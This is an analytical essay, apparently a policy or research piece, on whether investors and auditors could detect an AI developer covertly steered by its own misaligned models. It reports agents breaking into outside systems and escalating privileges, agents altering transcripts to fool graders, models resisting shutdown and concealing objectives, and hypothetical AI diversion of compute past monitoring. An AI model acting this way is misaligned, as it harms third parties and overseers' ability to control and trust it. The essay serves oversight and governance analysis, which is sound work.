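The best evidence on what suppliers see is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. In January 2024, the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and it collected material until that September. The staff blacked out or anonymized much of this material to protect trade secrets, so many of their findings are about "at least one" unnamed partnership.

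Some cloud firms received far more than financial accounts from their AI partners. One tracked its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one contract required the AI developer to provide financial and performance information. At least one partnership gave the cloud firm advance notice of important decisions, and several gave cloud firms access to core technology, such as the models themselves, training methods or source code.

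In at least one partnership, the companies could also exchange employees, who might spend most of their time working on a team at the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. No other investor is known to have such close access to an AI developer's staff. An engineer working beside them could see how much of their work they leave to AI, and might hear if any of them were worried about it.

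But cloud firms wanted this access for commercial reasons. They hoped to learn how to build frontier models, plan their data centers and sell the developers' models to their own customers. Engineers were there to make models run faster, help with training and fix faults. The key terms the FTC lists include no right to test a model for misalignment or to hear about safety incidents, although the redacted text could contain one.

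In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but did not control it. Microsoft had the usual protections of a financial investor and no right to appoint a director. Earlier agreements had let it appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

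Senior people at Microsoft and OpenAI were in regular contact, and OpenAI had to disclose certain information to Microsoft. The published decision omits what that information was, but the disclosures did not include the board's plan to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The CMA found that the board gave no prior notice to Microsoft, which learned of the plan only from Murati's last-minute warning.

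The CMA's decisions on Anthropic's partners contain less information about access. In September 2024, it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. Two months later, it concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, The New York Times reported from court filings that Google had no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

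At least one supplier has had rights that covered internally deployed models. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights until 2030 to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which the companies said included models intended only for internal deployment or research. Those rights would end sooner if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, which may be when an outsider's view of those models would be most valuable. The companies did not say in the announcement whether Microsoft's staff could observe these models in use, and later changes to the partnership may have altered the rights.

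The FTC warns that cloud firms could use what they learn from the AI companies they invest in to build competing products, which gives regulators a reason to limit their access. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership, although a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information. If regulators limit such access, the outsiders best able to judge a frontier AI company will know less about it.

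### Lenders

Lenders mainly want to know whether the borrower will repay them. Loan agreements usually require the borrower to provide regular accounts, confirm that it is within agreed financial limits, and promptly report any default. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Rating agencies often see confidential forecasts, but a credit rating is only an opinion about the risk of default.

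NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that it could be more likely to default under its financing agreements if it grows more slowly than it expects. Its lenders therefore have good reason to watch its revenue, but they could not tell from rising revenue that a developer was compromised.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It published the prospectus on October 26, less than a month before its shares began trading. SEC staff check whether these documents meet disclosure rules, not whether the company is a good investment or its models are safe.

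The prospectus has 335 pages, more than 90 of them about risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that SpaceX devoted 38 pages to risks when it listed. Chakravorti puts the prospectus at 240,000 words, or about 16 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A careful private investor could learn a lot from it, since it is the fullest disclosure that any of the companies dependent on outside investors has made about its own AI.

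In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down, conceal or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to Wang and Soni, who saw the draft (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic had reported an example of such behavior in 2025, from a fictional test scenario in which a Claude model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

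Tests like that one may become less useful as models improve. Models sometimes recognize an evaluation and change their behavior, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that it may therefore get worse at judging whether its models are aligned.

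The warnings that come closest to describing a compromised developer concern a company's internal use of its own models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Claude writes code, runs experiments, produces training data and helps evaluate the safety of later models. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior in this work could undermine its research, including its safety research, and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or the training of future models. CBS News adds that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

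Anthropic says that AI could advance its research faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models. Diario Popular reports that the company might recognize a major acceleration only after it had happened, because some of the indicators it monitors lag.

These warnings cover much of what could go wrong as a developer becomes compromised, but they are poor evidence of whether this is happening. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is compromised, and that healthy and compromised companies are equally likely to publish these warnings. After reading them, the investor should still think the chance is 5%.

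Investors learn more from accounts of past incidents, because these describe what models did. In one set of cybersecurity tests, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models gained access to outside computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one, a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

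Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinated with one another. It told the affected parties, suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its training. It also reported that models had bypassed network restrictions, given themselves unauthorized permissions, and declared tasks finished without checking the results.

The four models' break-ins are probably the ones that Anthropic began announcing in July, although NDTV describes them as previously undisclosed. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported in July that the tests involved went back to April, before the May funding round. Nobody has said publicly whether Anthropic knew about any of the break-ins by the time of that round or, if it did, whether it told the investors.

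The prospectus also contains some evidence that Anthropic will accept delays for security. The company put off the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

### What the prospectus leaves out

Nolan calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. But thezvi thinks they understate the danger, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. Anthropic had reason to list every risk, which protects a company from lawsuits, and to describe each one calmly, which helps it sell stock.

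The legal reasons could also make Anthropic less open. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors that people may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. Opponents could later quote a company's frank statements about its models, and a listed company has many more shareholders who might sue.

Investors are given fewer figures than warnings. Wang and Soni found no amount for safety spending in the September draft. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research during a sample week in July. Investors can't tell from one week whether that share is rising or falling. Anthropic has also promised to publish more data on how it uses its models to build new ones.

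Investors would learn more from facts about the people who supervise the AI. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI only once and says nothing about people losing their skills. He proposes that it publish a separate statement of risks to the public, explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An investor worried about a compromised developer would want the same information in numbers, such as how much of Claude's code a person reads before the company uses it and how often reviewers reject it. Such an investor would also want to know whether staff could shut down the company's AI agents without relying on another AI.

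### What a stock-market listing adds

A listed company has to keep reporting even when it isn't raising money. Under US rules, Anthropic must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. In 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

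None of these duties includes a test of a model's goals. Auditors check whether a company has fairly stated its revenue, costs and debts. They also examine its controls over financial reporting, but a newly listed company doesn't have to provide their opinion on those controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic would come in early 2028. Examining the controls could be useful if AI systems had taken over the bookkeeping, because the auditors would have to ask who or what could change the figures. They would have no similar reason to examine how a new model is trained.

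Companies must also report certain events within four business days, including major contracts, departures of directors and cybersecurity incidents they consider material. The definition of an incident covers unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or data, so an AI agent that gave itself access to Anthropic's internal systems might count. A break-in at another organization fits the definition less well, even if Anthropic's model carried it out. For cybersecurity incidents, the four days begin only when the company decides the incident is material, and managers at a compromised developer might base that decision on reports the AI had written.

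Investors can sue over false statements, and those who bought stock in the listing have the strongest claim. Anthropic would generally be liable for an important false statement in the prospectus even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and banks could defend themselves by showing they had investigated properly, which gave them a reason to ask questions before the sale. Someone who bought a share at the listing price of $83 and sold it for $50 before suing could claim up to $33. A buyer who paid $97 on the first day and sold at the same price could also claim no more than $33, because any amount paid above the listing price doesn't count. Anthropic could reduce the award by proving that the share price had fallen for other reasons.

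To win a lawsuit over statements in later reports, investors usually have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Managers who believed a misaligned AI's reports might have been neither dishonest nor reckless, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make their statements more accurate.

Courts give companies a reason to disclose incidents they know about. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook had misled them by warning that somebody could misuse its users' data, although the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it describes a danger as a mere possibility when its managers know it has already happened.

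Shareholders in a Delaware company, listed or not, can also ask to inspect its records if they have a proper purpose. In 2025 the state limited these inspections mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and directors' briefing papers. Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe its efforts but not its results.

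Going public can reduce what some early investors learn. Under the model venture agreement, their information rights end when the company goes public, although cloud firms keep any access their commercial contracts provide. US rules then generally prevent the company from giving important information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who agree cannot legally trade on it. If a worried shareholder asked how Anthropic's unreleased models had behaved in testing, Anthropic could refuse to answer, publish the answer, or share it in confidence, in which case the shareholder might be unable to sell.

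## Whether due diligence would reveal a company run by its AI

Even an investor who receives every document it is entitled to gets nearly all of them from the company. How much a careful check could uncover depends on who inside the company knows the truth. There are three cases:

1. Nobody knows. The AI systems pursue their own goals and the staff have not noticed.
2. Managers know and conceal it, perhaps to protect a funding round.
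3. The AI systems shape the information that managers and investors receive, so honest managers pass on false reports.

A company could move from one case to another. For example, staff might notice nothing for months, and then a manager who found out might keep quiet until a funding round closed.

### When nobody inside knows

Staff can miss a great deal even when AI systems leave plenty of traces. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this timeline:

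- May 26: Agents in training got onto the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw some unauthorized internet access and saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- June 27: A security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- July 5: After another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.
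- July 11–13: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- July 20: Following a new alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in a week after the attack ended and 23 days after the June alert. If an investor had asked its managers on July 15 whether the agents were responsible, the managers could honestly have said no.

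The people who handled the alerts knew more. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An investor would therefore do best to ask for raw records, such as the list of security alerts, the outage reports and the written reasons for letting a test continue, and might learn the most from interviewing the engineer who was on call that night.

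OpenAI took much longer to discover a breach in Australia. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), one of its agents was researching medical spending when it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and that it emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10. That was 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and the email went to an inbox that the agency checked once a day.

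An investor who started due diligence on the day of the breach and took 83 days, the average for a venture capital deal, would have finished on September 9, the day before OpenAI sent its email. For perhaps the first eight weeks, OpenAI couldn't have told the investor about the breach because it didn't know about it.

Australia's government learned of the breach from an email OpenAI sent. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is also checking tests going back to November 2025, so it was looking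 for some incidents most of a year after they might have happened.

A system trying to stay hidden for years would probably be harder to find than these agents, which were trying to complete their assigned tasks. But companies can also get faster at noticing dangerous behavior. OpenAI did not have the automated review system from its commercial products running during the tests. When it later ran that system on some of the Hugging Face transcripts, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

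### When managers know and conceal it

Investors have often missed frauds committed by people. Three well-known cases, Theranos, FTX and Builder.ai, give a rough idea of how well due diligence works against managers who lie. The figures for Theranos and FTX come mostly from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's cases against their founders, and those for Builder.ai from press reports.

| Company | Money raised | What investors saw | What they failed to check | Who exposed it |
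|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos (blood tests) | More than $700m | Demonstrations, reports bearing drug companies' logos, and a claim of more than $100m in revenue for 2014 (the true figure was little more than $100,000) | Whether the drug companies had written the reports, and which machines ran the tests | Former employees and The Wall Street Journal, 2015 |
| FTX (cryptocurrency exchange) | About $1.8bn | Audited accounts that showed a profit | Whether the founder's trading firm, Alameda, was using customers' deposits | CoinDesk, which published details of Alameda's balance sheet in 2022, and customers who then tried to withdraw their money | 
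| Builder.ai (app development) | More than $450m | Sales figures about four times too high | Whether the reported sales were real | New management, and a lender that seized most of the company's cash in 2025 |

Some of these investors limited their scrutiny because they wanted to get into the deal. An adviser to the DeVos family, which put about $100 million into Theranos, testified that her team had been careful not to upset its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, for fear of losing the chance to invest. Investors competing for a place in a popular AI company's funding round might be cautious for the same reason.

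Extensive due diligence doesn't always uncover problems. Temasek, a Singapore state investor, spent about eight months examining FTX before investing $275 million, and lost all of it. Public warnings don't always deter investors either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its work AI did, and the company raised most of its money after that.

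These cases make due diligence look worse than it is. When an investor catches a fraud early, it usually declines to invest, and the company never becomes famous. We therefore can't use the three cases to estimate how often due diligence fails, but they do show where investors could have found evidence. An ordinary laboratory could have repeated Theranos's blood tests, and Builder.ai's supposed customers could have told investors what they had bought.

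An investor who suspected the managers of an AI company could compare the safety reports that went to the board with the versions that went to investors, and read the minutes of meetings where managers decided to continue a project. It could also interview people who had recently left, without letting the company choose which ones.

Such interviews can be hard to arrange. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside safety evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this, and that Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, an investor would learn less from interviewing staff who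 are afraid to speak.

A company can also leave out important information without committing fraud. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents posted on outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a German software wiki with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI may have told some investors privately.

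The comparison with human fraud is limited because a compromised developer could be profitable and keep accurate accounts. Theranos, FTX and Builder.ai lied about whether their products worked or where their money was, and companies that do this tend to run out of cash. A compromised developer's managers would need to conceal only what the AI was trying to do, and nobody outside the company would lose money in the meantime.

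Insiders might not expose a company secretly run by its AI. Theranos employees felt guilty, left and talked to a journalist, but copies of a misaligned system might all keep the secret. On the other hand, many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators evidence they never get from a human fraudster. This advantage may be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of Astra, its newest flagship model, reveals about possible misbehavior.

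### When the AI shapes the information

The best evidence on this case comes from two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

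Many agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained altered records, and that the alterations were all small experiments and easy to spot. It found no case of an agent successfully editing the logs afterward, but could not rule this out.

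The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each had contained only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all. The average venture capital firm spends 118 hours on due diligence, which would be enough time to read two transcripts.

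METR therefore had AI assistants do most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the assistants' summary did not make the deception clear. METR found no sign that its assistants had lied, but says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

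If specialists investigating a known incident had to rely on AI in this way, busy managers probably will too. A manager at a compromised developer might read only an AI-written summary of an AI-written safety review. The AI might also have access to the developer's monitoring tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's internal systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

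If a company is run by its AI, an investor needs records that the AI cannot change. A bank can confirm a balance directly, and a cloud firm can report how much electricity and compute the company used. The investor could compare these with the company's own figures. A mismatch would be suspicious, but a match would show only that those figures were accurate.

Interviews could still help if the investor asked people how they knew what they were saying. An investor might pick one figure from a board report and ask a manager to trace it to the original record without using AI. It could also ask when someone last overruled the AI and how they found the mistake. A manager who couldn't remember a case might have a very reliable AI or might have stopped checking, and the investor should try to find out which.

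### What outsiders can see of internal deployment

Researchers have found that outsiders can see little of how companies use their own AI. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", although they thought that many existing and proposed laws could be interpreted to cover it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that users complain about a public product, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but information about an internal system comes out only when the company decides to release it.

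The 2026 incidents show that this is a little too strong. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki. Internal systems can leave traces when they reach the internet. But a misaligned system that needed only the company's own computers to achieve its goals would not have to leave any.

Laws have begun to cover companies' internal use of AI, but investors will learn little from them. California requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks of their internal use every quarter, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law provides for independent verification. The European Union's rules let companies decide whether a model has changed enough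 to need a new assessment. A proposed US federal law would be enforced only once a company released a system to outsiders.

They also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to investigate, but have to investigate to get it. An investor is in a slightly better position because it can withhold its money until the company answers its questions. For instance, it could ask for copies of the confidential summaries the company sends to California.

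Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, provide a good list of further questions. They found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, so they propose what companies should disclose. Their list includes:

- how much of the company's internal computing goes to running internally deployed models
- whether the models typically work for seconds, hours or days without a person directing them
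- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how
- whether the company has tried to get its models to fool its monitoring systems

These questions would be most useful when nobody inside knows of a problem, because answering them would require measuring things the company might never have measured. A company that found experts reviewed only 2% of training changes might worry before its investors did. Managers hiding a problem could give false answers, and so could an AI that produced the figures, so an outsider would have to check a sample by hand.

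Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some disclosures could help competitors or help misaligned models avoid safeguards. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Investors who back several AI companies may not qualify as trusted outsiders.

### Looking for diverted compute

Suppose a company spends $5 billion a quarter on compute and its AI diverts 1% to work that nobody has approved. That is $50 million a quarter, or $200 million a year.

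The diverted 1% could support a secret project roughly the size of OpenAI's search for past incidents of misalignment. That search uses about 7,000 graphics chips and is costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, or at least $45 million a quarter.

An ordinary financial audit would probably not reveal that a company is run by its AI. Auditors ignore errors that are too small to matter to investors, and a common starting point for that threshold is 0.5% of annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with $60 billion in revenue.

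Even if the auditors looked at smaller amounts, there might be no error to find. The supplier provided the compute, the company used it, and the accounts correctly record what it cost. Auditors could check every invoice and ask the supplier to confirm the total without learning that some of the machines were doing the AI's private work. The same would be true if the AI diverted 10%.

A better test would compare the capacity a company rents with the work its staff have approved. In a draft blog post, awestover suggests very good accounting of all compute to catch an AI that is secretly running on unmonitored machines. How well this works depends on how much the unexplained share of compute normally varies. Failed jobs, quick experiments and idle machines might leave an average of 5% unexplained, typically varying by 1 percentage point from quarter to quarter. If the AI diverted 1% of the total,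 the unexplained share would rise to about 6%. Ordinary variation would produce a figure that high about one quarter in six, so there would be little reason to investigate. If the share typically varied by only 0.1 points, the same rise would stand out.

The AI could defeat this test by labeling its own work as part of an approved project. It could also persuade managers to approve an experiment ten times larger than necessary. Investigators would then need to understand the research well enough to tell whether it required so much compute. At a compromised developer, where AI systems already choose most of the research, the AI might not need to steal compute.

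### Safety audits and embedded evaluators

Financial auditors could leave these questions to people who understand AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts get confidential access to AI companies and check their safety and security claims. The audits would cover internal deployment, and the auditors could interview staff and examine training processes, compute allocation and governance records.

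Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the first level, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they have more access and place less trust in what the company says. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

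An investor worried about a compromised developer would want the fourth level, and perhaps more. Even if auditors established that every manager was honest, they would have to find out whether the company's AI had deceived the managers. Audits at the lower levels could still catch many problems that staff had overlooked. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

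Companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions.

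OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators, Transluce and Goodfire, on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Both questions are directly relevant to an investor trying to find out whether a developer has been compromised.

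OpenAI's evaluators work under more restrictive terms than METR does at Anthropic. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the four evaluators chosen but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If Apollo began work when OpenAI signed, it would finish in March 2027, too late for anyone who invested in the November round.

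The companies still have a lot of control over who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

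METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much access matters. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its report. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. METR says it was aware that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

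The Decoder reports that METR has proposed independent inquiries after serious incidents to trace misbehavior back to its causes in training, and that METR acknowledges a full inquiry could last weeks or months. An investor facing a closing date could ask for a narrower report first and delay part of its payment until the full one arrived.

### Audit results as a condition of funding

A contract could make that delay automatic. An investor might hold back one tranche until independent auditors had examined the company's internal deployment. The contract would have to say who chose the auditors, what they could see and which findings would stop the payment. Investors would also need to negotiate for the full report, because Brundage and colleagues propose giving it to directors, executives and sometimes regulators, while other outsiders might get only a summary.

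How much an investor learned from an audit would depend on how often the audit was right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company is compromised, and that an audit raises a serious alarm at 40% of compromised companies and 5% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 companies, 50 would be compromised, and the audit would raise alarms at 20 of those and at about 48 healthy companies. An alarm would therefore raise the chance that a company is compromised from 5% to about 30%, while a clean audit would lower it only to about 3%.

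A clean result at this level of accuracy should therefore reassure investors very little. An alarm would be much more informative, but about 70% of the companies that set one off would be healthy, so it would make sense for the contract to pause payment and require a deeper investigation before canceling anything.

The condition would also have to bind the investor, because an investor that still expected a profit might waive it after an alarm. Several investors could agree that none of them would pay until the company passed, which would also stop the company from taking the money from a less careful member of the group.

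No investor has publicly adopted such a condition, and most of what companies have adopted is voluntary. The accord that several companies signed at the White House in September encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI has started to publish reports of misaligned behavior. Its first six reports, published on September 16, did not mention the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. An investor relying on those reports would have had to learn of the breach from the Australian prime minister. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI's rules put incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

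## Whether refusing capital would stop the company in time

An investor who becomes alarmed and refuses to pay doesn't switch anything off. The company keeps spending the money it already has, and its AI systems keep running, until it has no more cash or credit. The length of that period is its runway:

Runway in months = (cash + credit the company can still draw) ÷ net cash spent per month

Net cash spent is what the company pays out minus what its customers pay in. A company with $60 billion that spends $9 billion a month and takes in $4 billion has a net spend of $5 billion a month, which gives it a runway of 12 months. Unused credit adds to the runway only if the bank would still lend when asked, but a company can borrow early, while the bank is still willing. Many large companies did so in March 2020, when they feared that the pandemic would close the credit markets.

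### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The third-quarter loss works out to about $3.6 billion a month, so the $15 billion November round would cover about four months. Operating losses are only a rough guide to cash burn, because companies often pay for things long before or after using them. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives a forecast of $45 billion in cash burn for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027. At the 2027 rate of about $3.3 billion a month, the round would last four and a half months.

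OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance. In October 2024 a $4 billion credit line lifted its cash and available credit above $10 billion, according to Insider.gr's *H Anthropic έκλεισε χρηματοδότηση 2,5 δισ. δολαρίων*, but it has since raised more than ten times that amount.

We can roughly estimate OpenAI's cash at the end of 2026 from what investors promised. The March commitments came to $122 billion, or $87 billion without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Adding the $15 billion from November and subtracting the $45 billion that OpenAI expected to burn during the year leaves $57 billion. At the 2027 burn rate, that would last about 17 months, until roughly May 2028.

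The runway could be longer, since OpenAI also had whatever was in the bank when the year began, just after SoftBank's large December payment. It could be shorter if some of the March money hasn't arrived yet or comes as computing instead of cash. The 2027 forecast also assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to about $70 billion, and spending didn't change, OpenAI would burn $75 billion and the $57 billion would last nine months.

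The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock that OpenAI gave its employees in the third quarter. If investors lost faith in the company, its staff might ask for cash instead. That would cost nearly $0.9 billion more a month and shorten the 17 months to between 13 and 14. But if AI did most of the company's work, managers might let those employees leave.

### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

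The formula is harder to apply to Anthropic, which had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. A company that takes in more cash than it spends has no finite runway.

Anthropic also has a lot of money. Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* reports $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, a total of $131.7 billion. Anthropic received another $117.6 billion from its November stock sales, which would bring the total to $249.3 billion before fees if the balance didn't change much in between. The balance had apparently changed little by the end of September, when Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts it at about $132 billion.

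Anthropic also has some bank credit. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the company had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including available credit lines, so the lines total roughly $15 billion.

By comparison, Anthropic had compute commitments of $895.4 billion as of September 30. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a slightly higher total from an amended filing of November 10, along with a payment schedule. The monthly averages below are calculated from that schedule.

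| Period | Payments due | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $5.9bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $9.8bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449.3bn | $2.5bn |

Some of these costs overlap and should not be added together. The $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion are successive counts of the same commitments. Anthropic's quarterly expenses already include the compute it is using, so subtracting both a full year's expenses and that year's commitments from its cash would count that compute twice. The $34.5 billion that lenders committed for its Google chips is not an additional cost, because Anthropic's lease payments repay that debt.

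The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that can still be cancelled or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so Anthropic couldn't save much immediately by backing out.

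If every investor refused and every customer left on the same day in October 2026, Anthropic could still pay the first year's $70.7 billion and have $178.6 billion left. At $9.8 billion a month, that would last another 18 months, until about the spring of 2029. Anthropic would also have to pay for wages and electricity, so the money would run out sooner, but investors who refused today would still wait a long time for the effect.

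Anthropic has enough cash to be safe for a year or two, but after that it depends on others because it has committed to growing. In a milder case, where revenue stayed at about $17 billion a quarter through 2030, total revenue would be $289 billion, against commitments of $451.6 billion. Filling the gap would take about $163 billion of Anthropic's cash and leave roughly $87 billion for more than four years of wages and all other costs, including any of the unpriced chip purchases that fell due. Anthropic would probably have to raise more money, cut its plans or fail to pay.

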